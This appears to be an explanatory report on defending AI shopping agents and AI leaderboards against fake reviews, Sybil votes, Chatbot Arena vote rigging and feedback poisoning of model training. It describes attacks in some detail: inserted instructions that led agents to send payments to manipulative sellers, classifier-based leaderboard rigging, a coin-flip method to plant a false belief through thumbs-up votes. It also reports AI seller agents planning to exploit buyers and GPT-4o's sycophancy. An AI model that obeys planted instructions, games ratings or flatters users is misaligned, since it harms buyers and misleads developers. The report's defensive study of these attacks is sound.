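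Sellers can use the same method to find the best sentence. Buecheler and colleagues tested nine sentences on GPT-4o for each of five pairs of headphones, picked the strongest for each pair and measured its effect again. The effect was 13 percentage points larger than the average for the nine. They also found no sign that claims about popularity, expert approval and scarcity weaken each other when a seller combines them.

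### Resisting sales claims

Buecheler and colleagues tested no defences, but they checked their results by putting the question to GPT-4o in four wordings. The four popularity claims ranked the same each time, while the premium for the strongest varied by about 8 points, so rewording the request offers little protection.

The closest thing to a tested defence comes from ABxLab. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations, expert endorsements lost nearly all their effect and sometimes counted against a product. When they told the models that the user highly values such recommendations, the models chose the endorsed product almost regardless of price and rating. Such instructions are easy to add, but most users would want an expert's opinion to count for something without deciding everything, and neither instruction achieved that.

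Better models may be harder to fool. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested six ways that businesses in a simulated market could use their descriptions to manipulate customers' agents, from stirring up fear about competitors to inserting text that looked like instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all six. Weaker models paid manipulative businesses more than usual, and inserted instructions often got them to send all their payments to those businesses.

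In the later headphone tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted an 8% higher price for headphones with a popularity claim. This may be because the two pairs were otherwise identical, so the model had no other basis for choosing between them.

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up choices in which one product met all of the customer's requirements and each alternative missed just one. They then gave one of the alternatives an invented prestigious brand, a claim of high sales or a warning that only one was left. Models including Gemini 3 Pro often chose that alternative, even though they could identify the right product.

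### Judging reviews by their wording

A shopping agent could also try to spot fake reviews from their writing style. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested this with 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 written by ChatGPT o1. After analysing several thousand real reviews, they told the model to imitate the style of those reviews, including the typos.

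The 288 British adults who judged all 50 reviews were right 50.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They labelled 35.8% of the fake reviews and 34.2% of the real ones as fake. A verdict of "fake" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, so it was almost worthless as evidence.

Seven language models had accuracies between 35.6% and 50% at telling real reviews from fake ones, and on average they caught 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 accepted every review as real. DeepSeek-R1 rejected 31% of the fakes and 61% of the real reviews, so when it called a review fake, that was evidence that the review was real. The models' average stated confidence was about 86%.

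The errors followed a pattern that a manipulator could exploit. People distrusted glowing reviews, so they often rejected real praise and accepted fake complaints. Models tended to classify long reviews as real, whether or not they were.

The test used only 50 reviews and models from early 2025. Newer models may be better at spotting fakes, but they can also write more convincing ones. A detector trained to spot fake reviews might also do better. Meng and colleagues cite one that performed well, but they also cite studies suggesting that detectors can fail on text from models they weren't trained on.

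A more basic problem is that people write fake reviews too. The sellers that Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) studied in *Misinformation and Mistrust* paid people to write theirs, so even a perfect detector of AI-written text would miss these reviews. Research assistants monitored private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers bought fake reviews between October 2019 and June 2020.

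Reviewers' histories were more informative than the wording of their reviews. Gandhi and colleagues used a classifier that relies mainly on which products share reviewers. It was 86% accurate at identifying products whose sellers had bought reviews. They then flagged every reviewer who had given five stars to more than one suspect product. Among reviewers whose histories they could see, the flagged ones wrote 47% of the five-star reviews for products whose sellers were known to buy fakes, but 0.6% of the reviews for honest sellers' products. That gap is partly due to how they defined a suspicious reviewer. Even so, a shopping agent with access to reviewers' histories would probably learn more from them than from the text. Sellers could respond by recruiting new reviewers, though that may be harder than changing the wording of reviews.

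### Deceived buyers and suspicious buyers

Fake reviews can mislead shoppers into buying worse products. They can also lead shoppers who learn that fakes exist to stop trusting honest ratings and pass up good products. Gandhi and colleagues call these effects misinformation and mistrust, and built a model of the Amazon marketplace to measure each.

In the model, a product's quality q is the share of genuine reviewers who like it. If a share θ of its reviews are fake and positive, the overall share of positive reviews is:

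share of positive reviews = θ + (1 − θ) × q

A shopper who can't tell which products buy reviews has to average over the two possibilities:

estimated quality = chance of fakes × quality if there are fakes + chance of no fakes × quality if there are none

Suppose a product has thousands of reviews, 90% of them positive, and a shopper thinks there is a 40% chance that the seller bought some of them. In a survey, shoppers guessed on average that 38% of such a product's reviews would be fake. If 38% are fake and all the fakes are positive, the product's true quality is (0.9 − 0.38) ÷ 0.62, or about 0.84. The shopper's estimate is then 0.4 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.88. If 60% of the reviews are positive, the same calculation gives 0.50. Distrust therefore lowers the shopper's estimate much more for products with middling ratings than for those with excellent ones.

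Gandhi and colleagues showed 401 people Amazon product pages and asked how likely each seller was to have bought fake reviews. The average answer was 42% for sellers that had and 39% for those that had not. Another 100 people could also read the reviews, and their averages were 35.2% and 34.8%. People clearly couldn't tell the two kinds of seller apart. The averages are only a rough guide to what people believed, because the payment scheme gave the highest expected reward for answering 0% or 100%.

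The researchers then simulated the market with and without fakes, and with trusting and suspicious shoppers. The table shows how much shoppers gained or lost compared with completely trusting shoppers in a market without fakes.

| Market | Prices fixed | Sellers adjust prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, trusting shoppers | −0.73% | −0.79% |
| No fake reviews, suspicious shoppers | −0.04% | +0.15% |
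| Fake reviews, suspicious shoppers | −0.78% | −0.68% |

Suspicion reduced the loss from 0.79% to 0.68% when there were fake reviews and sellers could adjust their prices, but increased it slightly when prices were fixed. With adjustable prices, suspicious shoppers lost less because sellers of good products could no longer rely on ratings to stand out and had to compete on price, not because the shoppers made better choices overall. A single shopping agent doesn't affect prices this way, so it would gain nothing from general distrust. If millions of agents became suspicious, prices might fall, but at the expense of honest sellers.

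The benefit of mistrust is also too small to be certain. In the 2024 version of their paper, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li found that price competition more than offset the harm from mistrust, but in the revised version (2025) they conclude that it offsets only most of that harm. They also first found that fake reviews slightly raised Amazon's revenue, and now find that they ultimately harm the platform. The effect on sellers changed little. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, sellers that bought reviews sold 27.2% more units in the newer version, and honest sellers sold 4.4% fewer. The 2024 figures were 25.4% and 4.1%.

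The results give little support to the advice to ignore ratings completely, though neither version simulates shoppers who do so. In this model, fakes cost shoppers less than 1%, while Gandhi and colleagues cite earlier research in which Amazon's reviews brought shoppers large benefits. An agent that ignored ratings would give up those benefits and have to rely on something else. UCLA Anderson Review reports that shoppers often took a high price or a sponsored listing as a sign of quality, and that both are notoriously poor guides.

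Fake reviews can do much more damage when shoppers see them directly. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) used an experiment to estimate that shoppers lose about 12 cents for every dollar they spend. Fake reviews had less effect on people who distrusted reviews, and an educational intervention reduced the harm by 44%. Distrust can therefore help individual shoppers, especially if they know what to look for. A discounting rule is meant to give an agent the same ability.

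### Counting only verified purchases

Many sites mark reviews from people who bought the product there, but an agent that ignored all other reviews would still have counted most of the fakes that Gandhi and colleagues studied. The people who wrote them bought the product on Amazon, posted a five-star review with the "verified purchase" label, and got their money back from the seller through PayPal.

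The label makes faking reviews more expensive. For each fake, a seller loses the cost of making the item, plus about a quarter of its price in taxes and fees. For a $24 product that costs $8 to make, that comes to about $14, and some sellers pay the reviewer another $5 to $10. Genuine customers pay nothing extra, so the added cost falls only on sellers who fake reviews, as Spence's theory requires. But the cost is too low, because for most products with purchased fakes, the seller would earn back the cost of a review within a few quarters, according to the model. That calculation leaves out the risk of penalties, which can reach almost $52,000 per violation under a 2024 US rule.

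The rule works better against fake complaints. A competitor has to buy the product at full price and gets no refund from the seller, so each verified complaint costs it roughly $26 with tax, although it keeps the product. If the competitor can return the product and leave the review up, most of this protection disappears.

### Giving complaints more weight

If sellers mostly buy praise, complaints deserve more weight. With the likelihood ratios from the earlier example where half of all reviews are fake praise, a seller would need more than four extra positive reviews to offset one complaint. Offering unhappy customers a refund if they delete their reviews might be cheaper, and an agent that sees only the current page would not notice the deletions.

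Competitors pose the greater danger. Under these weights, two fake complaints would cancel almost nine positive reviews. If the agent assumed there were no fakes, the same two complaints would cancel just over three. The rule that protects the agent from sellers' self-praise therefore makes it almost three times as vulnerable to fake complaints from competitors.

Gandhi and colleagues calculated that buying fake complaints about a competitor is far less profitable than buying praise. The attacker pays full price for the competitor's product, some of the customers it drives away go to other sellers, and the competitor has a strong reason to investigate and report the attacker. But they assumed human shoppers. If agents reliably choose the best-looking product, a seller in second place could win nearly every customer that a fake complaint takes from the leader.

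An agent could reduce this risk by combining the two rules, giving complaints extra weight only if they come from verified purchases. No study described here has tested either rule, or the combination, on an AI shopping agent.

### Shrinking small samples

A product with five positive reviews out of five has a perfect score, but that says less about its quality than 450 out of 500. An agent can allow for this by adding imaginary reviews that reflect the average product. For example, it could add ten reviews, six of them positive:

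score = (positive reviews + 6) ÷ (all reviews + 10)

The product with five reviews now scores 11/15, or 0.73, and the one with 500 scores 456/510, or 0.89.

Indirect evidence supports giving more credit to products with many reviews. In the Amazon data, the median product that bought fake reviews had 77 reviews, compared with 274 for its close competitors. UCLA Anderson Review calls a high number of reviews one of the best signs that a rating is credible, but reports that shoppers paid little attention to it. The headphone tests don't show whether AI agents pay more attention to it, because both products always had the same number of ratings.

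A seller can respond by buying more reviews. Under this formula, a new product with no genuine reviews needs 17 fake ones to reach a score of 0.85, which would cost $238 at $14 each. A product with only genuine reviews that satisfies 90% of its customers needs 50 reviews to reach the same score. Adding more imaginary reviews to the formula would raise the price of cheating, but it would also keep the scores of good new products near the average for longer.

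The formula also doesn't correct for fake reviews once there are many of them. If a product satisfies 41% of its customers and half of its reviews are fake and positive, its score will settle at about 0.7 as it collects more reviews.

Shrinking does soften small attacks by competitors. One fake complaint cuts the new product's simple average from 1 to 0.83, but its adjusted score only from 0.73 to 0.69. Ten fake complaints would still bring the adjusted score down to 0.44.

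### Discounting bursts and repetition

A seller that recruits reviewers in a hurry may get many reviews within a few days, so an agent could give less weight to reviews that arrive together. The evidence for this rule is weaker than for the others. Gandhi and colleagues recorded when sellers were recruiting, but they didn't test whether bursts of reviews could identify fakes. A sale or a mention on television can also bring in many genuine reviews at once.

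Sellers could easily avoid the rule by spreading their purchases over several weeks. A fake review keeps attracting customers for as long as it stays up, so sellers lose little from a short wait.

Discounting bursts of reviews would protect a product from a clumsy attack, such as dozens of fake complaints in one day. It would also hide real problems. If a factory ships a faulty batch, the complaints will arrive together, and the agent would discount them when they matter most. A competitor could also exploit the rule by buying a burst of obviously fake praise for a rival's product, so that agents distrust its genuine reviews from the same days.

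*ANTIDOTE* (2026) analyzes the content of reviews instead of their timing. Its method merges claims about a product's attributes, so repeating a claim adds little and praise that mentions no attribute can't accumulate. Fifty reviews that just call a pair of headphones amazing would have little influence. But a seller could ask a language model for fifty reviews with different invented details, and a competitor could do the same with invented faults. Merging can also discard useful information, because fifty independent reports of a dead battery are much stronger evidence than one.

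A shopping agent that could filter out every fake review would still be exposed to sellers that earn good reviews honestly and then start cheating. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) had AI agents act as sellers in a simulated market and examined their plans for signs of manipulation. Nobody had told them to exploit the rating system, but all of them planned to take advantage of buyers near the end of the simulation, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them.

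## Fake votes in rankings, leaderboards and model training

Unlike a review, a vote has no text for an agent to examine. It shows little more than that some account cast it, so the weight it deserves depends on who controls that account. Agents encounter votes in product rankings, on forums and in leaderboards that compare AI models. Developers also train models on users' votes, so a few hundred clicks can have a lasting effect on what a model believes.

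### Counting accounts when accounts are free

Suppose each honest voter picks the better of two products 60% of the time, independently of the others. Each vote has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so a lead of ten votes multiplies the odds that the leading product is better by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. But if any seller can open ten fake accounts for free and vote with them (a Sybil attack), sellers of bad products can produce that lead as easily as sellers of good ones, and the lead's likelihood ratio falls to about 1.

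Douceur considered two ways to check identities without a central authority. The first is to make each identity prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute. An attacker with the computing power of 50 ordinary computers can still pass as 50 parties. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, the attacker can reuse its machines and pass as any number. The second is to admit newcomers if enough existing members vouch for them. Once an attacker controls that many members, it can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others.

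### Trust that starts from known accounts

A site could instead weight each account by its reputation, based on how other accounts have rated it. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that no useful rule can prevent parties from improving their reputations by creating extra identities if it uses only the pattern of ratings and treats all accounts alike. An attacker can build a complete copy of the network out of fake accounts, including a double of the most trusted member. Because the copy has the same pattern of ratings as the original, the rule must give the double the same top score.

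A sybilproof rule therefore has to start from specific accounts the agent knows are genuine. Suppose an agent trusts Ann, whom it knows, up to 5 units, and Ann trusts Xavier up to 2. Xavier's reputation is the most trust that can flow from the agent to him, which is 2. If he creates a thousand accounts that all praise him, his reputation stays at 2, because any trust that reaches him or those accounts still has to pass through Ann's link to him.

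Cheng and Friedman showed that such rules are sybilproof if trust can't grow as it passes along a chain and an account can't gain by splitting in two. Rankings need a stricter rule, because an attacker can also rise by withdrawing its support from accounts above it. Measuring trust along only the best path solves this, since an account that depends on the attacker for its best path can't outrank the attacker anyway.

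These results limit each account's score but not the accounts' combined score. In the example, each of Xavier's thousand accounts could have a reputation of 2, and an agent that added up their votes would give him a weight of 2,000. To prevent this, the agent can calculate the flow to all voters together, so that Xavier's accounts share 2 units.

This protection also makes the agent ignore honest strangers, because it cannot distinguish a thousand real customers whom nobody in the trusted network knows from a thousand sybils.

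### Allowing for a limited number of fakes

An agent that can't tell which votes are fake may still be able to put an upper limit on how many are. This assumed limit is called a *corruption budget*. It might be based on the price of an account, since an attacker with $500 can buy at most 50 accounts at $10 each.

If F of n votes are fake, the share of positive votes is off by:

error = (positive fakes − F × share of positive votes among honest voters) ÷ n

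If at most F of a product's n votes are fake, its share of positive votes is off by at most F/n in either direction. Suppose two products have 1,000 votes each, up to 50 of them fake. Each share may be off by up to 0.05, so the gap between them may be off by up to 0.10. Honest voters are also only a sample of all customers, which adds about 0.04 to the margin at the 95% confidence level when the shares are near one half. An agent using this bound shouldn't rank one product above the other unless their shares differ by more than about 0.14.

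That margin is right if the attacker can change honest votes, for instance by taking over accounts. It is too cautious if the attacker can only add votes. Suppose each product has 1,000 votes, with 60% positive for the first and 54% for the second. If 50 of the first product's positive votes are fake, 550 of its 950 honest votes are positive, or 57.9%. If 50 of the second product's negative votes are fake, 540 of its 950 honest votes are positive, or 56.8%. The first is still ahead in this worst case. When fakes are only added, the gap needs to exceed only 5 percentage points plus the allowance for sampling error.

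More votes always reduce sampling error, but they reduce the error from fakes only if the attacker can't add fakes in proportion to the total. Fifty fakes among 100,000 votes shift a vote share by at most 0.0005. If 5% of votes are always fake, the error can be up to 0.05 regardless of the total.

### Rankings that learn from clicks

A shopping site usually has to rank products while votes are still coming in. Customers mostly look at the top few products, so the ranking determines which products get further feedback. If fake users push a good product to the bottom early on, few real customers will see it and correct the mistake.

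Computer scientists study this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees a reward only for the one it chose. It tries to earn as close as possible to what it would by always choosing the best one. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) adds an adversary who can alter some of the rewards. The total corruption, C, is the largest change the adversary makes to any reward in each round, added up over all rounds. If each reward is 0 or 1, as when it records whether a user clicked, C is the number of rounds the adversary corrupts.

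A standard learner tries all the options in turn and drops one for good when its average reward falls below another's by more than chance would explain. This margin shrinks as trials accumulate. An attacker can use fake feedback in the early rounds, when the learner has little data, to make it drop the best option. One of the paper's examples is a bot that keeps running searches that trigger a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it. The number of fakes needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds. Once the learner has dropped the best option, it keeps earning less than it could, even if all later feedback is honest.

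If C is known, the learner can add C/n to each option's margin, where n is the number of times it has tried that option. This is the same correction as F/n for votes. With a budget of 50, the correction is 0.5 after 100 trials, which makes it almost impossible to drop any option, and 0.05 after 1,000. The wider margins make the learner keep trying bad options for longer, even if nobody attacks.

Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to ranked lists in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*. They showed that ranking algorithms that are optimal without fake users can settle on very poor rankings when fake users are present. When the site knows the number of fake users, their algorithm includes that number in the margin by which one product must beat another before moving above it. A product can then still rise on genuine clicks, but a burst of clicks from up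 to that many fake users can't permanently set its position.

### When the number of fakes is unknown

Sites rarely know how many votes are fake. If the learner assumes too few, its guarantee fails, and if it assumes too many, it wastes time on bad options. Lykouris and colleagues avoided choosing a number by running several learners in parallel.

1. The fastest learner handles most rounds and reaches a conclusion quickly, but a few fakes can fool it.
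2. Each slower learner handles a smaller random share of the rounds, so it also receives a smaller share of the fakes. One that handles one round in 64 gets, on average, fewer than one of 50 fakes.
3. When a slower learner rejects an option, all the faster ones have to drop it too.

The adversary doesn't know in advance which learner will handle a round, so it can't aim its fakes at the slow ones. The learners' total loss grows in proportion to the number of fakes, whatever that turns out to be. But the guarantee is weaker than with a known budget, because the part of the loss that comes from fakes is multiplied by the number of options and by a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds.

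*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) presents a method that also needs no budget and loses less. Golrezaei and colleagues also have a version for an unknown number of fake users. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) covers users who read down a list and click the first item that appeals to them.

No algorithm can remove the damage entirely. Lykouris and colleagues proved that any learner that performs nearly optimally without fakes must, in some cases, lose an amount proportional to the number of fakes when they are present. The best an agent can hope for is to limit the harm from each fake, so that a handful can't make it abandon the best option permanently.

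### Rigging a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by user votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site then reveals the models' names. Developers advertise high rankings, and an agent choosing a model for a task might consult them.

The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings:

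chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. The site finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together.

Voting-based leaderboards hide models' names to stop people from voting for a favourite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this anonymity easy to break. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model family more than 90% of the time, but the site already discarded votes from conversations where a model gave its name. The researchers instead collected 50 answers to the same prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier on which words appeared. With well-chosen prompts, it could tell a target model from the others more than 95% of the time.

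They then simulated an attacker on about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted for its target whenever it thought it had recognised the target, and otherwise didn't vote.

| Model and change in rank | Fake votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Llama 13B, 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
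| Llama 13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to enter about 60 prompts for each vote near the top of the ranking because each model appears in only a small share of battles. Without defences, the attacker would spend almost nothing beyond the roughly $440 needed to build the classifier. The site had some defences at the time, and its operators told the researchers that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

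The 3,127 votes that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place are less than 0.2% of all votes. So few were enough because the top models' ratings are close together. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that even with no attack, removing less than 0.3% of the ratings changed the top model on most platforms. In an earlier experiment, cited in *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025), bad votes making up 10% of the total could move a model by up to five places.

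Given the corruption budget, an agent should treat the top few models as tied. It loses little by doing so, since models with nearly equal ratings win nearly equally often. The difference between first and second place matters much more to the developer than to the agent.

### Votes that don't involve the target

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a way to raise a target model's ranking by voting in battles where it doesn't appear. The site fits all the ratings together, so every vote can affect every model. Suppose the target has won half of its battles against model B, so the two have similar ratings. A vote for B over some third model raises B's rating, and the target's rises with it. If the third model is just ahead of the target, the vote also lowers that rival's rating.

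The attacker identifies both models in each battle and casts whichever vote most improves the target's position relative to the model above it. In simulations with 20,000 rigged votes, this moved the target up about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 when the attacker voted only in the target's own battles. Voting in other models' battles still raised the target 5 or 6 places when it never appeared, so the site can't stop the attack by showing a suspicious model less often.

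Min and colleagues say that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's ranking. Their count isn't directly comparable with the one in the table, because they count every battle the attacker joins, which corresponds to prompts entered. Most of the targets in their main tests also started far down the list, where ratings are based on fewer votes.

In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker had to rely on its own imperfect classifier. It moved four models up an average of about five places with the full voting history, and about three with only the public ratings. An attacker that always recognised its target but voted only in the target's battles gained about two places.

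### Raising the price of a vote

Huang and colleagues compared defences by how much they add to the cost of an attack:

cost = number of accounts × price per account + number of actions × price per action + cost of the classifier

Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, and limiting actions per account means an attacker needs more accounts. If accounts cost $1 each and allow 50 prompts, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first place would take 4,120 accounts and cost about $4,600 instead of $440. Most honest users already have an email address or phone number, so logging in takes them little effort, as Spence's condition for an informative signal requires. But Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

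A site could also ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before. The attacker would then need a new classifier for every prompt. Huang and colleagues estimate that each would cost about $2.20, which would bring the cost of the same attack to more than $450,000. But an attacker may not need a new classifier each time, because Min and colleagues trained a larger one that identified the right model out of 25 nearly 80% of the time on prompts it had never seen. The rule would also fail against a developer that hides a recognisable pattern, or watermark, in its own model's answers.

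A site can also look for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. Huang and colleagues' test detected attackers that voted at random in battles without their target. An attacker could avoid detection by following the public ranking in those battles. The site could publish slightly wrong ratings to expose anyone who copied them, but honest readers would then get a less accurate ranking. The indirect method is also hard to detect. When about 20% of the votes cast by Min and colleagues' attacker were normal, the test detected it only 20% of the time, and the attacker kept more than 85% of its gain in rank.

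The researchers also tried discarding surprising results. If the ratings gave one model more than a 70% chance of winning and it lost, the site ignored the vote. The indirect attacks still gained 6 or 7 places, compared with about 10 without the filter. The rule also seriously distorts honest voting. A model expected to win just over 70% of its battles should lose nearly 30%, but ignoring those losses makes it appear to win every time. This exaggerates existing gaps between models and makes it harder for an underrated model to rise.

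Huang and colleagues accept that nobody can stop an attacker with enough money to hire many real people to vote. These defences are meant to make F small enough that the ranking is still useful.

### What the site has changed

Before the two studies appeared, the site already had bot protection and rate limits. In early 2025 it was adding a login and automated tests for bots. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, now out of date, named Sybil attacks as a concern and promised statistical checks and optional logins.

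According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns in September 2025. In January 2026 it started applying its existing filters more consistently, including the one for models that reveal their identity, and extended the removal of duplicate votes to images and video. In March 2026 it restricted voting on videos to the person who wrote the prompt, whereas previously other members of a chat community could also vote. Faking a vote on a video therefore takes slightly more effort, because an attacker has to enter a prompt for each one.

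Arena still invites users to cast as many votes as they like, according to its *FAQ*, but it doesn't count votes cast after the site has revealed the models' names. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. At that minimum, 50 fake votes could shift a model's share of wins by up to 5 percentage points, equivalent to about 35 rating points for a model that wins half its battles.

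The site also now releases only part of its voting data, whereas its older policy was to release all the votes behind the public ranking. This makes the strongest version of the indirect attack harder to plan, because it requires the voting history, but also makes it harder for outsiders to check for rigging.

In June 2026 Arena added a leaderboard for agents that relies partly on what users do, such as whether they download a file or repeat a request, instead of on votes alone. Faking a whole working session takes more effort than faking a vote, but an AI agent could still do it.

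### Votes as training data

Chatbots often show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each answer, and some developers use these votes to train the model to give more answers like the ones users approved. A user can't write the answers, so an attacker seems to have little control.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way around this limit. They invented an animal called a wag and planted a belief in it as follows:

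1. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin. On heads, it should reply that the wag is an African jungle animal that likes apples, and on tails, that no such species exists.
2. The model gives the false answer about half the time.
3. The attacker gives false answers a thumbs-up and true ones a thumbs-down.
4. The developer trains the model on this feedback, mixed with ordinary feedback from other users.

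The coin flip matters because training has the most effect on answers the model gives only some of the time. If the model never gave the false answer, there would be nothing to reward, and if it always did, the reward would change little.

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, of which 200 came from the attacker. Before training, the model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had added "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer checking only such tests wouldn't have noticed the attack.

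The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 200 fake examples, the model never repeated the claims about wags. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 examples, it repeated the claims only 16% of the time. A second common training method also produced much smaller effects. The false answer appeared in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of free answers. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to the first method's, which seems to overstate the second method's effects.

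More worryingly, the attacker also rewarded programs that don't check whether a website is genuine, a mistake that lets criminals intercept data. After training with 200 fake examples, the model made this mistake in 60% of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

### Why honest votes didn't dilute the fakes

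In another test, the attacker planted false financial news, such as a report of a 9% fall in the stock market. The model chose the false headlines 34% of the time before the attack, and 73% of the time with 100 fake examples among 10,000 ordinary ones.

If a developer averaged these votes, 100 fakes among 10,100 could shift the result by at most 1 percentage point, but training doesn't average votes. According to Hillel and colleagues, the fake votes all push the model in one direction on one subject, and the ordinary votes don't counteract them because they are about recipes, homework and other subjects. In the corruption budget, n should be the number of votes that bear on the same question. Nobody else had voted on whether wags exist, so the attacker supplied all the relevant votes, even though its share of the total was small.

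To limit the damage, a developer therefore has to cap each user's influence on each subject, not just each user's share of all the feedback. Such a cap would stop one account from supplying 200 examples about wags, but it wouldn't stop 200 fake accounts from supplying one each. Developers could also reject feedback on prompts that dictate the possible answers, but the study didn't test either defence.

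The experiments used two small models, and commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. Still, an attacker needs only the access an ordinary user has.

These votes take a second to cast, but deleting them doesn't repair a model already trained on them. As with any poisoned training data, the developer has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

### Genuine votes that misled a model

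Even genuine votes can mislead a model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this seemed to have weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

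The votes were real evidence that users liked an answer, but not that it was right or good for them. If people approve of a flattering wrong answer as often as an honest right one, a thumbs-up has a likelihood ratio of 1 for correctness. A filter for sybils would have found nothing, because the voters were real and most of them presumably voted sincerely.

OpenAI's automated tests and its trials with a small group of users had looked good, but some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It had given a large number of votes that took little effort more weight than a few careful judgments.

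The company could reverse the change within days because it still had the previous version and users noticed the problem quickly. Reversing it also discarded whatever the update had improved. A planted fact about an obscure subject could remain much longer, since few users would ask about it.

### Forums for agents

Identities are even easier to create on sites built for AI agents, because a program can open accounts and post from them. Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and vote on each other's posts, opened in January 2026 and soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz (2026) found in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people owned these agents, roughly 88 each. Anyone could register more with a short program, and the site could not check whether an account belonged to an AI agent or to a person pretending to be one.

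An agent reading such a forum can't infer much from the number of votes on a post. Even if every account belongs to a genuine AI agent, 88 agents with the same owner may follow the same instructions.

Douceur's solution was a central authority that vouches for identities, but the open internet has no such authority for agents. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that other safeguards depend on. Until such standards exist, a site can require a deposit for each account or limit the influence of new accounts until they have built a good record.

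Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, takes the second approach in a protocol for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. An agent's reputation is:

reputation = a ÷ (a + b)

Both a and b start at 1. The value of a rises when the group accepts the agent's contribution or the agent's vote matches the final decision, and b rises when the opposite happens. An agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones has a reputation of 9/12, or 0.75. Its voting weight combines this score with a measure of trust that spreads from agents endorsed by the administrators, as trust did from Ann to Xavier. New agents have a fixed minimal weight and can't review other agents' contributions until they have taken part often enough.

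Agents also submit their votes in secret before anyone sees the results, so they can't copy each other. Johnson simulated 100 agents of seven kinds, some unreliable or hostile, and measured what share of the accepted entries were good.

| Conditions | Simple majority vote | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate adversity | 79.1% | 82.6% |
| Severe adversity | 74.0% | 80.7% |

Secret voting contributed the most, at more than 8 percentage points. Weighting by reputation added 3.2 points under moderate adversity and 6.9 under severe adversity. Without adversity, the protocol did slightly worse than a simple majority vote.

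Johnson leaves a full analysis of deliberate attacks to later work, so the simulation doesn't show how well the protocol would work against an attacker that opens thousands of accounts. It also doesn't test the discussion supposed to precede each vote, or the penalties for misconduct.

Giving new accounts minimal weight delays an attacker, but a program can easily wait. Fake accounts (Sybils) can build a reputation by voting with the majority on easy questions, then use it on the question the attacker wants to influence. Rewarding agreement with the majority also penalises an honest agent that is right when most others are wrong.

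Sybils can also gain trust from agents that have had no good experience with any other agent, because these agents divide their trust equally among all accounts. If 900 of 1,000 accounts are sybils, a newly endorsed agent would pass nine tenths of its trust to them. Dividing that trust among the endorsed agents instead would prevent this.

Johnson also points out that agents with different owners may run on the same language model and so make the same mistakes. Their votes then aren't independent even if every account is genuine, so no identity check can solve the problem. The protocol is open to any agent in order to attract different models, but it doesn't require a mix.

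## Many agents repeating one source

Ten AI agents researching the same company may each return a well-argued warning that it is about to default, all based on one credit report. The agents are genuine and honest, so an identity check would find nothing wrong, but their warnings together contain no more evidence than the credit report. Three analysts would provide much more evidence if one had examined the company's accounts, another its bank payments and the third its suppliers.

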